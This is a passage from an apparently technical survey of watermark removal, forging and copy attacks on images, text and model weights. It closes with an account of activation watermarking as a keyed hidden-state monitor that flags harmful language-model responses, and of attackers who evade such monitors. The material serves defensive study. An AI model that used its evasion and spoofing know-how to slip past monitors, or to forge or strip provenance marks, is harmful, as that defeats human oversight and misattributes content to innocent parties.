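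UnMarker removed every mark and stayed within the limit, so hiding the key did not protect the marks. The random walk did much better here than in Harel-Canada and colleagues' tests on text, although it needed 50 rounds of repainting per picture. WatermarkAttacker succeeded only once, so regenerating a picture isn't enough by itself to remove a mark.

The forensic column matters when the attacker wants the picture to pass as ordinary. In the main tests, the forensic detectors recognised at least 99% of each attack's output, with a false-positive rate of about 1%. *RemTraceNet* (2026) also found that traces of 23 removal methods could be learned from few training examples. This defence requires samples from the attack in question, and ordinary handling weakens it. After JPEG compression, the detector for UnMarker caught 70% of that attack's output. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under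 idealised assumptions, a remover could leave no trace by keeping the picture's content and, as in the grass example, drawing all other detail afresh from the distribution of unmarked pictures.

### Removal with ordinary image editors

Attackers no longer need specialised software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general image models, with a short text instruction and no knowledge of the protection, against six schemes that hide small changes in pictures, including the PRC and VINE watermarks. These models outperformed existing attacks designed for particular schemes, and larger, more advanced models did better. Attempts to design two of the protections to resist this attack failed. Pleimling and colleagues thought VINE's use of low frequencies was promising, but cropping 0.7% of the picture destroyed its mark.

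Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Prompt Is Enough*, passed marked pictures through six public editors from OpenAI and Google, producing 1,800 outputs. They explain the loss of the mark with a result from information theory. If an editor first condenses the picture into an internal representation $Z$ and then draws the output $y$ from it, the output can't contain more information about the hidden message $b$ than the representation did:

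$$I(b;y) \le I(b;Z)$$

If $Z$ encodes the scene but not the message, even the key holder can't recover the message. Yang and colleagues don't know how the commercial editors work internally, so this remains a hypothesis for those editors.

The results varied greatly between schemes. An error rate of 50% means the decoder does no better than chance. GPT Image 1 raised the error rates of all three tested watermarks to between 46% and 49%, but it also changed a typical pixel by about 50 brightness levels. Google's Nano Banana 2 changed a typical pixel by about eight levels. It left DwtDct, a wavelet watermark, with 41% errors and RivaGAN with only 12%. For a 32-bit message, 12% errors means about 28 correct bits. An unmarked picture would match that many only about once in 100,000 cases, so a detector that checks only for the mark's presence could still work. Such a detector would not work for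 DwtDct, because about one unmarked picture in five would match as well as a marked picture with 41% errors.

Newer versions of both companies' editors were more faithful to the picture and, on average, preserved more of the watermark. An editor that copies fine detail more exactly tends to copy the watermark too. These results seem to conflict with Pleimling and colleagues' finding that better models remove more, but the most advanced model in their comparison was GPT Image 1, which was the most destructive and least faithful editor in Yang and colleagues' test.

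Tailored attacks can still defeat marks that survive general attacks. StegaStamp, which outlasted SpreadMark in one of Song and colleagues' redrawing tests, fared worse in "Erasing the Invisible", a removal contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Contestants in one track were told the watermarking algorithms but not their parameters, and those in the other were told nothing, according to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025). They could check their scores five times a day. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that the entry placed fifth of 65 and removed the mark from all 150 test pictures with little loss of quality.

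Reliably removing a watermark from a single picture is still difficult without feedback or knowledge of the scheme. *ProxyEraseAgent* (October 2026) explains that a gentle change may leave the mark intact, while a stronger one may degrade the picture unnecessarily. *DeMark* (2026) notes that UnMarker can take five minutes per image and noticeably reduces its quality. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) tries to build one remover for many families of watermarks, based on the observation that many marks occupy a small residue separate from the picture's content.

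Some new designs make removal depend on a key, but only when it is done with the design's own tool. *FiLM-CAM* (2026) includes such a tool for authorised users. With a random key, the tool fails, and 81% to 83% of the message bits remain readable. This shows that outsiders can't misuse the tool, but they can still try to remove the watermark with an image editor.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) gives a proof of security against attackers who can query the detector. One step of the proof replaces the detector with one that always returns "no" when a change exceeds a set size. The guarantee is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' theorem because their random walk does not limit the size of the change. Its practical protection depends on how much an attacker can change an image before people notice, and image editors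 now make large changes that look natural.

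## Forging a mark

A forger has to make the detector fire on an item that the key holder never marked, and the paraphrasers and image editors that remove a mark without the key don't help with this. In the 10,000-sample example, random noise with a standard deviation of 18.5 removed half the marks, but no amount of noise reliably creates one. If an attacker has no information about the carrier, an item they prepare sets off the detector about one time in a million, whatever they do to it. Practising on a surrogate key doesn't help, because a mark made with that key has almost no correlation with the true carrier. A forger needs something that depends on the real key, such as a marked item or the detector's answers.

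Once the attacker has an estimate of the carrier, forging a mark is about as easy as removing one. Adding 0.48 times the exact carrier brings a typical unmarked item up to the threshold, while removal took a change of 0.53. If the attacker uses the average of 100 marked items instead of the exact carrier, forging takes a change of 0.67 and removal takes 0.74.

Removing a mark hides where an item came from, whereas forging one gives the item a false origin, which often harms someone who had nothing to do with it. *DITTO* (2025), a paper on forging text watermarks, gives the example of disinformation that a detector attributes to a reputable source. A forged mark can also make a real photograph look AI-generated. If a press agency marks its authentic pictures, a forger can add that mark to a fake to make it look authentic. In a system that monitors a chatbot, a forgery would be a deliberately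 triggered false alarm.

The defences also differ, and can conflict. The research news site AIhub points out that robustness, which protects a mark from removal, also enables "piggyback" spoofing, in which an attacker slightly edits a genuinely marked text and the mark survives. Suppose a text watermark makes half the vocabulary green, and 150 of the 200 tokens in an answer are green where chance would give 100. The score is 7.1 standard deviations above chance. If someone reverses the answer's meaning with a few edits that reduce the green count to 140, the score is still 5.7. A detector that finds the mark after an honest user's small edits will also find it after these, unless it can distinguish edits that change the meaning.

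### The copy attack

Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel showed in *Watermark copy attack* (2000) that a forger may need neither the key nor knowledge of the method. The forger estimates a picture's watermark by filtering, adapts the estimate to a second picture and inserts it there. Kutter and his colleagues tried this on commercial and non-commercial schemes and found it very effective.

Filtering works because neighbouring pixels in a real picture resemble each other, while neighbouring entries of a carrier don't. Suppose a filter could estimate each host sample in the example to within a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, without including any of the mark in its estimate. Subtracting the filtered picture would leave the carrier plus noise of equal strength, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the carrier. Averaging 100 marked items with unpredictable samples gives the same cosine. Adding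 this remainder to another picture raises the score by 1, as much as a genuine mark does, and changes a typical sample by 1.4.

If the mark carries a message, the attacker copies it without being able to read it, and can't choose a different one.

### Tying the mark to its content

The standard defense against forgery is to make the mark depend on the content that carries it. Cayre and colleagues compare such a mark to a digital signature, which is valid for only one document. They acknowledge that the first authentication schemes used a constant mark, but by 2005 they considered the need for content-dependent marks well established.

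Doerr and Dugelay's defence against averaging varies the mark with a short keyed summary of the picture. This would also stop a forger from simply copying a mark from one picture to another, because the detector would look for a different carrier in the second picture and the copied mark would score about 0. But a summary that survives compression can't cover every detail, and a forger can change whatever it leaves out. In *Watermarking Schemes Provably Secure Against Copy and Ambiguity Attacks* (2003), Adelsbach, Katzenbeisser and Veith warn that signing only the perceptually significant parts of a work leaves room for attacks.

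Copyright disputes have a related problem, the *ownership deadlock*. A pirate subtracts a new mark from the owner's published picture and presents the result as the true original, so the published picture appears to contain both marks. Each party's "original" also appears to contain the other's mark, and nobody can tell from the marks who marked the picture first.

Cayre and colleagues leave both attacks out of their theory of security because they regard them as faults of the protocol, the rules that say what follows when a detector finds a mark. The attacks call into question the link between a mark's presence and its meaning. In their view, a watermark has no legal value as proof of ownership, and the proof is an entry in the register of a trusted body such as an authors' society, which should also do the marking. A pirate could still create the deadlock, but the register would settle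 who owns the work.

Designers had tried to prevent the deadlock by requiring owners to use a one-way function to compute their marks from the original picture, their name and their key. A pirate can't work backwards from a chosen mark to an original that produces it. But Adelsbach and colleagues explain that the pirate can invent originals and keys, compute the resulting marks, and test each one until the detector finds a match in the disputed picture. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, this takes about a million tries on average, and the pirate can make them all in private.

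Their remedy is to accept a mark only if it includes a trusted party's cryptographic signature. They prove that a forger without access to that party has a negligible chance of success if the signature scheme is secure. The proof covers only detectors that use the unmarked original. Secure signatures at the time could also take several thousand bits, far more than many image watermarks carry. SpreadMark, for example, carries 30.

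### Erasing without writing

If a mark only signals its presence, an attacker with a good estimate of the carrier can detect, remove and forge it. A key that is equivalent to the owner's for reading such marks is therefore usually nearly equivalent for writing them, meaning that the owner's detector accepts the marks it produces. If a mark carries a message, an attacker may have some of these abilities without the others.

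The clearest case is the substitutive scheme, in which the embedder writes 64 message bits over secret positions in a string of 512. Cayre and colleagues consider a pirate who has several marked strings and their originals but doesn't know the messages. Wherever a marked string differs from its original, the pirate has found a secret position. A random message changes about half of the 64 bits, so after $j$ pairs the expected number of known positions is

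$$64\,(1 - 2^{-j})$$

That is 32 after one pair, 48 after two and 63 after six. But the pairs don't show which position holds which bit of the message, and there are $64!$ possible orders, or about $2^{296}$. The pirate can erase messages by scrambling the bits at the known positions, and can see when two strings carry the same message, but can't read a message or write a chosen one. Someone who knew the messages instead of the originals would also learn the order, and so could read messages and write chosen ones too.

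A pirate who doesn't know the order can still mount a copy attack. If the pirate copies the bits at the 64 positions from a marked string to the same positions in an unmarked one, the second string will carry the whole message. Only a mark that depends on the content would prevent this.

### Forged marks on AI images

Forging can also be easier than removing. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) built WmForger, which Gesny and Giboulot later used in their removal tests. It replaces the copy attack's filter with a neural network that rates how clean a picture looks. The researchers, at Meta and ETH Zurich, trained the network on photographs and copies with artificial waves, lines and noise, without any real watermarks. The attacker needs one marked picture, but not the watermarking method or access to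 the detector.

They tested four neural watermarks by copying marks from 100 pictures onto 100 others. The table gives the share of message bits the decoder read correctly, where 50% is chance.

| Watermark | Forged from one marked picture | Forged by averaging 100 marked pictures | Left after removal with WmForger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| MBRS | 83% | 91% | 64% |
| TrustMark | 61% | 61% | 60% |
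| Videoseal | 83% | 59% | 49% |

CIN was easy to forge and hard to remove. Even after attempted removal, about 26 of its 32 bits were correct, and only about 1 in 4,000 unmarked pictures would match that many. Removal destroyed most of TrustMark's message, but its forged marks were weak, since about 2% of unmarked pictures would match a 100-bit message as well as the forged ones did.

Souček and colleagues attribute most of these differences to how much each watermark depends on the picture. CIN and MBRS add nearly the same pattern to every picture, so averaging recovers it. Videoseal's embedder varies the pattern from picture to picture, which defeats averaging, but its decoder largely ignores the picture and accepts a pattern copied from another one. TrustMark may have resisted because its embedder and decoder both depend heavily on the picture, though that is a guess from one scheme. Cayre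 and colleagues had called content dependence well established twenty years earlier, but some neural watermarks still had none. Souček and colleagues recommend training decoders to reject marks taken from other pictures.

The forgeries were visible. They changed a typical pixel by about seven brightness levels, compared with about twelve for averaging. Warfare, an earlier program that needed 1,000 marked pictures, changed a typical pixel by less than three levels, but its forged messages were only 50% to 93% correct.

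WmForger doesn't work on *semantic* watermarks such as Tree-Ring, which affect the objects and layout of a generated picture, but other methods do. AlphaGalileo's *Semantic watermarks for AI image recognition can be easily manipulated* describes two attacks, by researchers including Erwin Quiring, that each need only one marked reference picture. The first alters the hidden representation of a real photograph so that the detector classifies the photograph as AI output. The second generates new pictures with the same mark from any prompt. The attacker can use an image generator unrelated to the provider's.

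Keeping the method secret doesn't prevent forgery either. *WMCopier* (2025) trains an image generator on marked pictures and reports a high rate of successful forgery against several schemes, including Amazon's closed one.

### Forged marks in text

Anyone who can prompt a watermarked language model can collect marked text, and may be able to choose prompts that reveal more about the key. Reynolds, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models*, did this with a watermark whose key has two parts, a secret order of the vocabulary $\pi$ and a list of secret numbers between 0 and 1. To choose each token, the model adds up the tokens' probabilities in the secret order until the total reaches the next secret number $\xi$. It writes the token $\pi(k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

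$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(\pi(i)) \ge \xi$$

If the token list starts with "tea" at a probability of 0.6, followed by "coffee" at 0.4, a secret number of 0.7 selects "coffee". The scheme is called *distortion-free* because, averaged over random secret numbers, every token appears exactly as often as it would without a watermark. The detector tests whether a text fits the secret numbers better than it would by chance.

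Reynolds and her colleagues at JPMorgan and UCLA assumed an attacker with generous access, who knows the scheme and can see the probabilities of the most likely tokens through the model's interface. The provider always uses the same key, and a public detector reports p-values, which the attacker can use to check forgeries. The attacker doesn't know either part of the key at first and infers both from the model's answers.

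They prove that the key has exactly one equivalent, obtained by reversing the secret order and replacing each $\xi$ with $1-\xi$. The two keys almost always select the same tokens, so a forger can use either one. In the substitutive scheme, by contrast, the ambiguity prevented the pirate from writing a chosen message.

The tests of the attack covered four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 100 texts of 50 tokens for each condition. The median p-value was 0.0001 for genuine marked text and 0.4 to 0.5 for unmarked text. Forgeries made with only half the secret order also had a median of 0.0001 on every model. With a quarter of the order, the medians stayed below 0.001, but many individual texts did not pass as marked.

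The effect on quality varied by model. Median perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, was 16.3 for genuine marked text on Llama 3.1 and 26.5 for forgeries made with half the order. For the smallest model, the two medians were nearly equal. These figures exclude the least fluent 5% of texts in each batch.

It is unclear how many queries the attack needs. Reynolds and colleagues estimate tens of thousands for a full reconstruction, but also report recovering the order with fewer than 100. They have the model choose between two tokens at a time, and sorting Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens this way takes around two million comparisons. If each query makes one comparison, both figures can apply to only part of the vocabulary.

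Green-token watermarks had already proved forgeable. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), attacked five of them without using the detector to learn the pattern. With Mistral-7B as the attacker's model, between 72% and 97% of the forgeries passed at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, depending on the watermark and the type of text. According to Reynolds and colleagues, that attack took 30,000 queries. In *DITTO*, the attacker trains another model on the watermarked model's output, and the new model picks up the watermark along with the rest of the original's style, so the attacker doesn't need to estimate a key.

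A provider may be able to recognise such imitations. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) found that all the forgery methods of the time that learned from marked text left statistical traces, and it developed tests that use these traces to distinguish forged from genuine marks. The tests rely on errors in what the forger has learned, so they would fail if the forger had recovered the exact key and ran the same model, because the same procedure would then produce both the forged and the genuine text.

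## Earlier exchanges between watermarking and neural networks

By 2026, researchers had been moving methods between watermarking and machine learning for almost a decade. Erwin Quiring, Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck argued for this most explicitly in a 2017 preprint, *Fraternal Twins*, and an expanded version, *Forgotten Siblings* (2018). They said that researchers in the two fields had developed similar attacks and defences without noticing each other's work.

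### A common framework

A classifier and a watermark detector both take in a list of numbers and return an answer, such as "spam" or "marked". Each divides the space of possible inputs along a boundary. An attacker who wants a classifier $f$ to give the wrong answer $y^*$ about an item $x$ looks for the smallest change $t$ that takes the item across this boundary:

$$\arg\min_t\, d(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+t) = y^*$$

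Here $d$ measures the size of the change. The same formula describes watermark removal if $f$ is a watermark detector, $x$ a marked picture and $y^*$ the output "no mark". Reconstructing a classifier from its outputs likewise corresponds to estimating a watermark from a detector's outputs. For example, the blind Newton attack can be used unmodified on a classifier.

Quiring and colleagues also noted that the two fields differ. A classifier's boundary has to fit its training data, while a watermark designer can choose almost any boundary that makes the mark detectable, so some watermarking defences have no use in machine learning. Averaging marked items is an attack specific to watermarking, and tampering with training data is specific to machine learning. Their framework therefore covers attackers who submit queries, but not those who collect marked examples.

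*Forgotten Siblings* reports a version of the neural-network attack on Broken Arrows. It also reports two experiments in which a defence developed in one field protected a system used in the other.

Sensitivity attacks often submit pictures that no ordinary user would. Quiring and colleagues used this in a defence taken from machine learning, adding a plausibility check to a simple correlation detector. The check measures how far a submitted picture is from the three most similar ordinary variations of the protected picture, such as brighter, noisier or compressed copies. If the distance is too large, the detector answers at random.

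They ran the blind Newton attack on 50 marked photographs. Without the check, the attack removed every mark. With a loose limit on the distance, it removed 6% of them, and with a tighter one it removed none, while the detector still accepted every ordinary variation. The tightest limit they tried rejected 4.47% of ordinary variations. The check needs a stored set of variations for each protected picture, which would be awkward for a public service that checks any upload. They did not test an attack that submits only plausible pictures.

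Quiring and colleagues borrowed a defence from watermarking that looks for suspicious numbers of queries near the boundary, and used it to protect decision trees. A decision tree is a classifier that sorts items into groups, called leaves, through a series of questions about their features. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had shown that outsiders could copy such a tree from an online service by varying one feature at a time and searching for the values at which the answer changed. To detect this, Quiring and colleagues drew a margin around each leaf's boundaries and compared the number of queries inside the margins with the number outside.

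Across five datasets, extracting every leaf of an undefended tree took between 108 and 9,615 queries. With the defence, the service blocked the attacker after 9% to 20% of the leaves had been extracted, and it never mistook simulated honest users for attackers. The defence was weaker against attackers who prepared for it. An attacker who sent 40 random decoys with each real query copied the smallest tree completely and 8% to 48% of each of the others. An attacker who knew half the training data and drew the decoys from it copied every tree.

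These experiments support carrying over results about attackers who learn from a system's answers. In both, the attacker could set the system's exact input numbers and then see its answer. The experiments don't show what happens when an attacker controls those numbers only indirectly or never sees the answer.

### Marks in a network's weights

Other researchers put watermarks inside neural networks, mainly so that owners could recognise stolen copies. The first method came from Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. They took one layer of an image classifier and averaged its weights across the layer's filters, which gave a list $w$ of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. They read each bit of the message by multiplying this list by a row of a secret table $X$ of random numbers:

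$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji}\,w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each row of $X$ serves as a carrier, as in a spread-spectrum watermark with a message. But instead of adding the carriers to finished weights, Uchida and colleagues changed the quantity that training minimises:

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda\,E_R(w)$$

$E_0$ measures the network's errors on its ordinary task, $E_R$ is large when the message bits are wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A large network usually has many settings of its weights that work about equally well, so training can find one that also carries the message. A network trained with a 256-bit mark misclassified 7.97% of test images, compared with 8.04% for one trained without a mark. Writing the message into an already trained network, with every bit correct, raised the error to 10.57%.

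All 256 bits of the watermark remained correct after further training, and also after Uchida and colleagues set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero. When they zeroed the smallest 80%, two bits were wrong.

Anyone with a copy of a watermarked network can read the marked weights and change them. Uchida and colleagues compared the weights of marked and unmarked networks and concluded that embedding a mark with a random key did not significantly alter their distribution. Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, found that embedding did alter it. An attacker can use the change in the weights' statistics to detect the mark and determine its length, then use that length to embed a new mark that overwrites the old one.

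The attacker draws a new key for this and doesn't need the owner's. In the 10,000-sample example, a single surrogate carrier hardly affected the true one, but a network layer can be much smaller and the new mark can use many carriers. Uchida and colleagues had tried adding a second 256-bit mark, which corrupted 30.9% of the original bits in a layer with 576 averaged weights, 8.6% with 1,152, and 0.4% with 2,304. This pattern makes sense because 256 random carriers span almost half of the dimensions in the smallest layer but only a ninth in the largest.

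An attacker can also change the network's structure without changing what it does. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) describes adding dummy neurons, which change the number of weights the owner has to read and so, in effect, desynchronise the mark. Against a related scheme that marks the scale parameters of normalisation layers, this attack left at most 55.86% of the bits matching, where chance would give 50%.

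Weight watermarks show that training can add a keyed signal to a network with almost no loss in performance. They also show that a random key doesn't guarantee that the mark will be hidden. But these results don't establish how reliably a detector could read a mark in hidden states, because hidden states change with each input while weights stay fixed.

### Marks in activation statistics

Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepSigns*, moved the mark from the weights to the activations. They trained image classifiers so that each class's activations at a chosen layer clustered around a mean, and put the mark in the means of a few selected classes. To read it, the owner runs training images from those classes through the suspect network, averages the activations, multiplies the average by a secret random table and converts the results to bits. Averaging makes the mark easier to read than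 it would be from a single input.

Their marks in hidden layers had between 4 and 128 bits. The marked networks' accuracy ranged from 0.4 percentage points below that of the unmarked networks to 2.2 points above it. The owner could still read every bit after further training, and after an attacker who knew the method and the marked layer embedded another mark with a different key.

In this setting, the suspected thief runs the network, and so holds the activations and can alter them by retraining. The owner needs the activations to read the mark, but a thief who offers the network only as an online service may not provide them. Rouhani and colleagues therefore added a separate one-bit mark that the owner can check from the network's predictions. By contrast, a provider that monitors its own language model holds the activations itself.

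Rouhani and colleagues wanted the DeepSigns mark to leave no noticeable trace. They compared histograms of marked and unmarked activations and judged that the mark had preserved the distribution. In *RIGA* (2019), Wang and Kerschbaum applied a stricter test by training a neural network to recognise marked classifiers from their weights. The network recognised DeepSigns marks with more than 90% accuracy, so although the mark was defined in the activations, it had left a pattern in the weights that produce them.

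That test assumed an unusually well-informed attacker who knew the classifier's training data, its architecture and the location of the mark, and had many marked and unmarked examples. Wang and Kerschbaum call this assumption overly strong. They also developed a countermeasure that trains the marked classifier against a detector until the classifier's weights resemble those of an unmarked one. Detection accuracy then rarely exceeded 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

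DeepSigns is a precedent for training keyed information into activations. The network's owner reads the mark from activations averaged over chosen images, and the tests don't show whether a keyed signal can identify one harmful response among many harmless ones. Wang and Kerschbaum's test recognizes that a network carries a mark, which is easier than locating the mark's secret directions, so it doesn't show that an attacker could find the key.

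### Directions that a network learns from data

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, used secret directions to test whether someone had trained a network on a particular collection of images. They started with a network that converts each image into a vector of features. For each class of images, they drew a random direction $u$, then changed the pixels slightly to move the features along $u$, at an image quality of 42 decibels.

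A classifier trained on these pictures learns a weight vector $w$ for each class and compares it with the features of new pictures. Because the marked features all shift along $u$, training tends to turn $w$ towards $u$. The owner measures the cosine between $w$ and $u$. If the classifier wasn't trained on marked pictures, $u$ is a random direction unrelated to $w$, and the probability of a cosine at least that high follows from the same geometry as the cone detector's false-positive formula. Sablayrolles and colleagues combined these probabilities across all classes into a single p-value.

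A network trained from scratch develops its own features, which need not line up with those of the original network. So before testing such a network, they ran unmarked pictures through both networks and fitted a linear map from one set of features to the other.

They marked 1% of ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures. When they retrained only a classifier's final layer, the p-value was about $10^{-38}$, and accuracy fell by 0.24 percentage points. The evidence was weaker when they trained the whole network from scratch. The p-value was then about $10^{-4}$ for the same type of network and ranged from about 0.007 to about one in eight million for three other types. The mark could also pass to a second network that had learned by imitating the first one's outputs. With 2% of the pictures marked, the p-value for the second network was just below 0.001.

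The person who trains the network has the marked pictures, can compute their features and can change both the pictures and the network. Only the directions are secret. Sablayrolles and colleagues thought that analyzing the feature space would probably reveal them, as Doerr and Dugelay's attack had done with marked images. They described their method as a proof of concept that withstands only "blind attacks", such as changes of architecture or training. They left attackers who know the method, as Kerckhoffs assumed, to later work. *Mendata* (2023) presents an attack that tries to clean marked training data so that the p-value is at least 0.05.

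Radioactive data shows that ordinary training can carry a random direction into a network strongly enough for a cosine test to detect it. But the test examines the finished weights, and its strong result comes from combining evidence across 1,000 classes. The paper doesn't show how well a cosine test would work on the hidden states from one input.

### Marks in learned image features

Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces*, applied a cosine test to single inputs. Their method watermarks pictures with a neural network in place of the wavelet transform used in older schemes. The network had learned without labels to give similar features to different versions of the same picture, such as cropped or recoloured ones.

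The embedder adjusts the pixels in 100 small steps until the picture's 2,048 features lie inside a double cone around the secret direction. It works on the pixels because a neural network has no simple inverse that would convert altered features back into a picture. At each step, it applies a random operation such as rotation, cropping or blurring, which favours changes that still work after such edits.

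Fernandez and colleagues used 100,000 pictures to learn a transformation that centres the features and equalises their variation, so that the false-positive formula would hold even though the features of real pictures favour some directions. They then set the false-positive rate at one in a million, which puts the edge of each cone about 84 degrees from its axis. The detector fired on one of ImageNet's 1,281,167 unmarked pictures, close to the average of 1.3 that the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the formula can work for features computed by a neural network, at least after this correction and on ordinary pictures.

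The mark also survived many changes that defeat older schemes. At 40 decibels, the detector found 97% of marks after a 25-degree rotation and 95% after cropping to half the picture's area. With a network trained on labelled pictures instead, those rates were 54% and 79%. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that training with labels discards information that classification doesn't need, which leaves less room for a mark. Even with the better network, cropping to a tenth of the area cut detection to 39%.

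Anyone who has a marked picture and the same network can compute the marked features and alter them by changing the pixels. Fernandez and colleagues tested compression, cropping, screenshots and other ordinary edits, but not attackers who try to estimate the secret direction or use the network to work out how to remove the mark. Their results therefore support the cosine test's accuracy and robustness, but do not establish whether it is secure.

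### Trapdoors for adversarial inputs

Image marks identify pictures that their owner has altered in advance, whereas a monitor must recognise an attacker's input from the activations. Shan and colleagues took the second approach in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), which proposes protecting image classifiers with *trapdoors*.

A trapdoor is a weakness that the defender deliberately trains into a classifier. A program that searches for a small change to an input that will fool the classifier is likely to find and exploit this weakness. The altered input then produces activations similar to the signature the defender recorded for the trapdoor, and the detector flags it. Shan and colleagues report high detection rates against six standard attack programs, with a negligible effect on the classification of normal images.

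A later study by Nicholas Carlini largely defeated the detector.

Of these precedents, trapdoors are the closest to the activation watermark in purpose, since both use a planted signal in the activations to catch misuse. The defender keeps the signature and reads the activations, while the attacker influences them through the input. Many standard attack programs also need the classifier's weights, and anyone with them can compute the activations too. Shan and colleagues' results support the idea that a planted signal can expose attackers who don't prepare for it. But results from an image classifier can't establish whether a secret random direction in a language model can withstand attackers who do prepare.

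## How activation watermarking works and how it was tested

An embedder marks a picture by adding the carrier to the host. Aremu and colleagues instead train the language model to produce the secret direction in its activations when it writes a harmful response. Because the model is its own embedder, this watermark can fail in a way that media watermarks can't. If training hasn't taught the model to treat a certain kind of response as harmful, the model won't produce the mark and the detector will miss the response.

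The paper came out in March 2026. Its third version, out by late July, had a different main measure, an additional rival monitor and a stricter definition of an attacker who prepares for the monitor.

### The assumed attacker

The attacker wants a harmful response that the detector doesn't flag. For a detector with the secret key $k$, the evasion rate is

$$\varepsilon = \Pr[\,D_k(\pi,x)=0 \mid x \text{ is harmful}\,]$$

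where $\pi$ is the prompt, $x$ is the response, and $D_k$ is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't.

The attackers know everything but the key, including which base model the provider fine-tuned and how the provider draws keys. They have unlimited prompts and computing power, but they can't query the detector or see the deployed model's hidden states. Since the detector gives them no feedback, Aremu and colleagues assume that the chance of evasion doesn't rise as attackers send more prompts.

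They consider these assumptions realistic because Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described their monitoring, and many services run openly released models such as Qwen and Kimi. They add a key because attackers can evade hidden-state monitors without one, as Bailey, Serrano and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2026).

The July version calls an attack *adaptive* only if the attacker uses the output of some version of the monitor, under any key, to build or select prompts. Retrying after each refusal does not count, because the attacker is responding only to the model. To practice evading an activation watermark, an adaptive attacker has to train a surrogate model with a surrogate key.

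### Training the model to write the mark

The provider picks one or more layers of the model and uses the key to draw a random direction for each:

$$w_\ell \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $d$ is the length of its hidden states. The formula means that each of the $d$ entries is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters and hidden states of 3,584 numbers. In that many dimensions, a hidden state typically has a cosine of about 0.017 with a random direction. The original model therefore has almost no signal along $w_\ell$, so training has to create one.

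For each token $t$, the program computes the cosine between the hidden state $h_t^\ell$ and the direction for that layer, then adds up the cosines for the chosen layers:

$$c_t = \sum_{\ell} \frac{h_t^\ell \cdot w_\ell}{\lVert h_t^\ell\rVert\,\lVert w_\ell\rVert}$$

The training examples come from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts with harmful and harmless responses. A harmful response often begins innocently, so another model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, finds the first token that makes it harmful. Training ignores the tokens before that point. For a harmless response, it uses all of them. If $J$ is the set of tokens that training uses, the quantity to minimise is

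$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \sum_{t \in J}\left[\mathrm{KL}_t - \lambda\,r_t\,c_t\right] & \text{for a harmful response} \\[4pt] \sum_{t \in J}\left[\mathrm{KL}_t + \lambda\,r_t\,c_t\right] & \text{for a harmless response} \end{cases}$$

With the minus sign, a higher cosine lowers the loss, and with the plus sign it raises it, so training moves the hidden states of harmful responses towards the secret direction and those of harmless responses towards its opposite. The weight $r_t$ rises steadily from 0 at the first token in $J$ to 1 at the last, because harmful responses tend to become more explicit as they go on. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the watermark.

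$\mathrm{KL}_t$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the fine-tuned model for differing from the original. It compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and is 0 when they agree. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. If the fine-tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is about 0.04. If it gives them equal probabilities, the penalty is about 0.37. Training can therefore make small changes with little penalty, but large changes incur a much higher one.

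Uchida and colleagues had also added a watermark term to a network's ordinary training goal, but their mark was a fixed message in the weights. An activation watermark has to appear in only some responses, so the model must also learn which ones. Aremu and colleagues describe this as distilling a text-based monitor into the model's hidden states. The model learns from labelled examples what should trigger the signal, which appears along the random direction.

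An earlier version of the paper reports a search over 72 configurations, covering three layers, three learning rates, four watermark strengths and two ways of weighting tokens. The best results came from the lowest learning rate, a strength of $\lambda = 5$ and layer 23, the deepest of the three. The rising token weights consistently did better than equal weights. The search measured detection on the same families of jailbreaks as the main results. Aremu and colleagues say they tuned $\lambda$ on separate validation data, but if they chose other settings by their jailbreak scores, the reported results would be somewhat optimistic.

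Fine-tuning took about four hours on a single GPU, so a provider could replace the key fairly often, at least for a model of this size.

### Scoring a response

The detector doesn't know where a response turns harmful, so it scores all the tokens of the response:

$$T_k = \frac{\sum_t v_t\,c_t}{\sum_t v_t}$$

The weight $v_t$ is the token's position divided by the length of the response, so later tokens count for more. In a response of four tokens, the weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the cosines are −0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.15, twice the plain average of 0.075. The detector flags the response if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau_k$.

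The provider sets the threshold by scoring harmless responses. With 1,000 responses and a target false-positive rate of 1%, $\tau_k$ lies between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. Aremu and colleagues fix the threshold for each key before testing any attacks.

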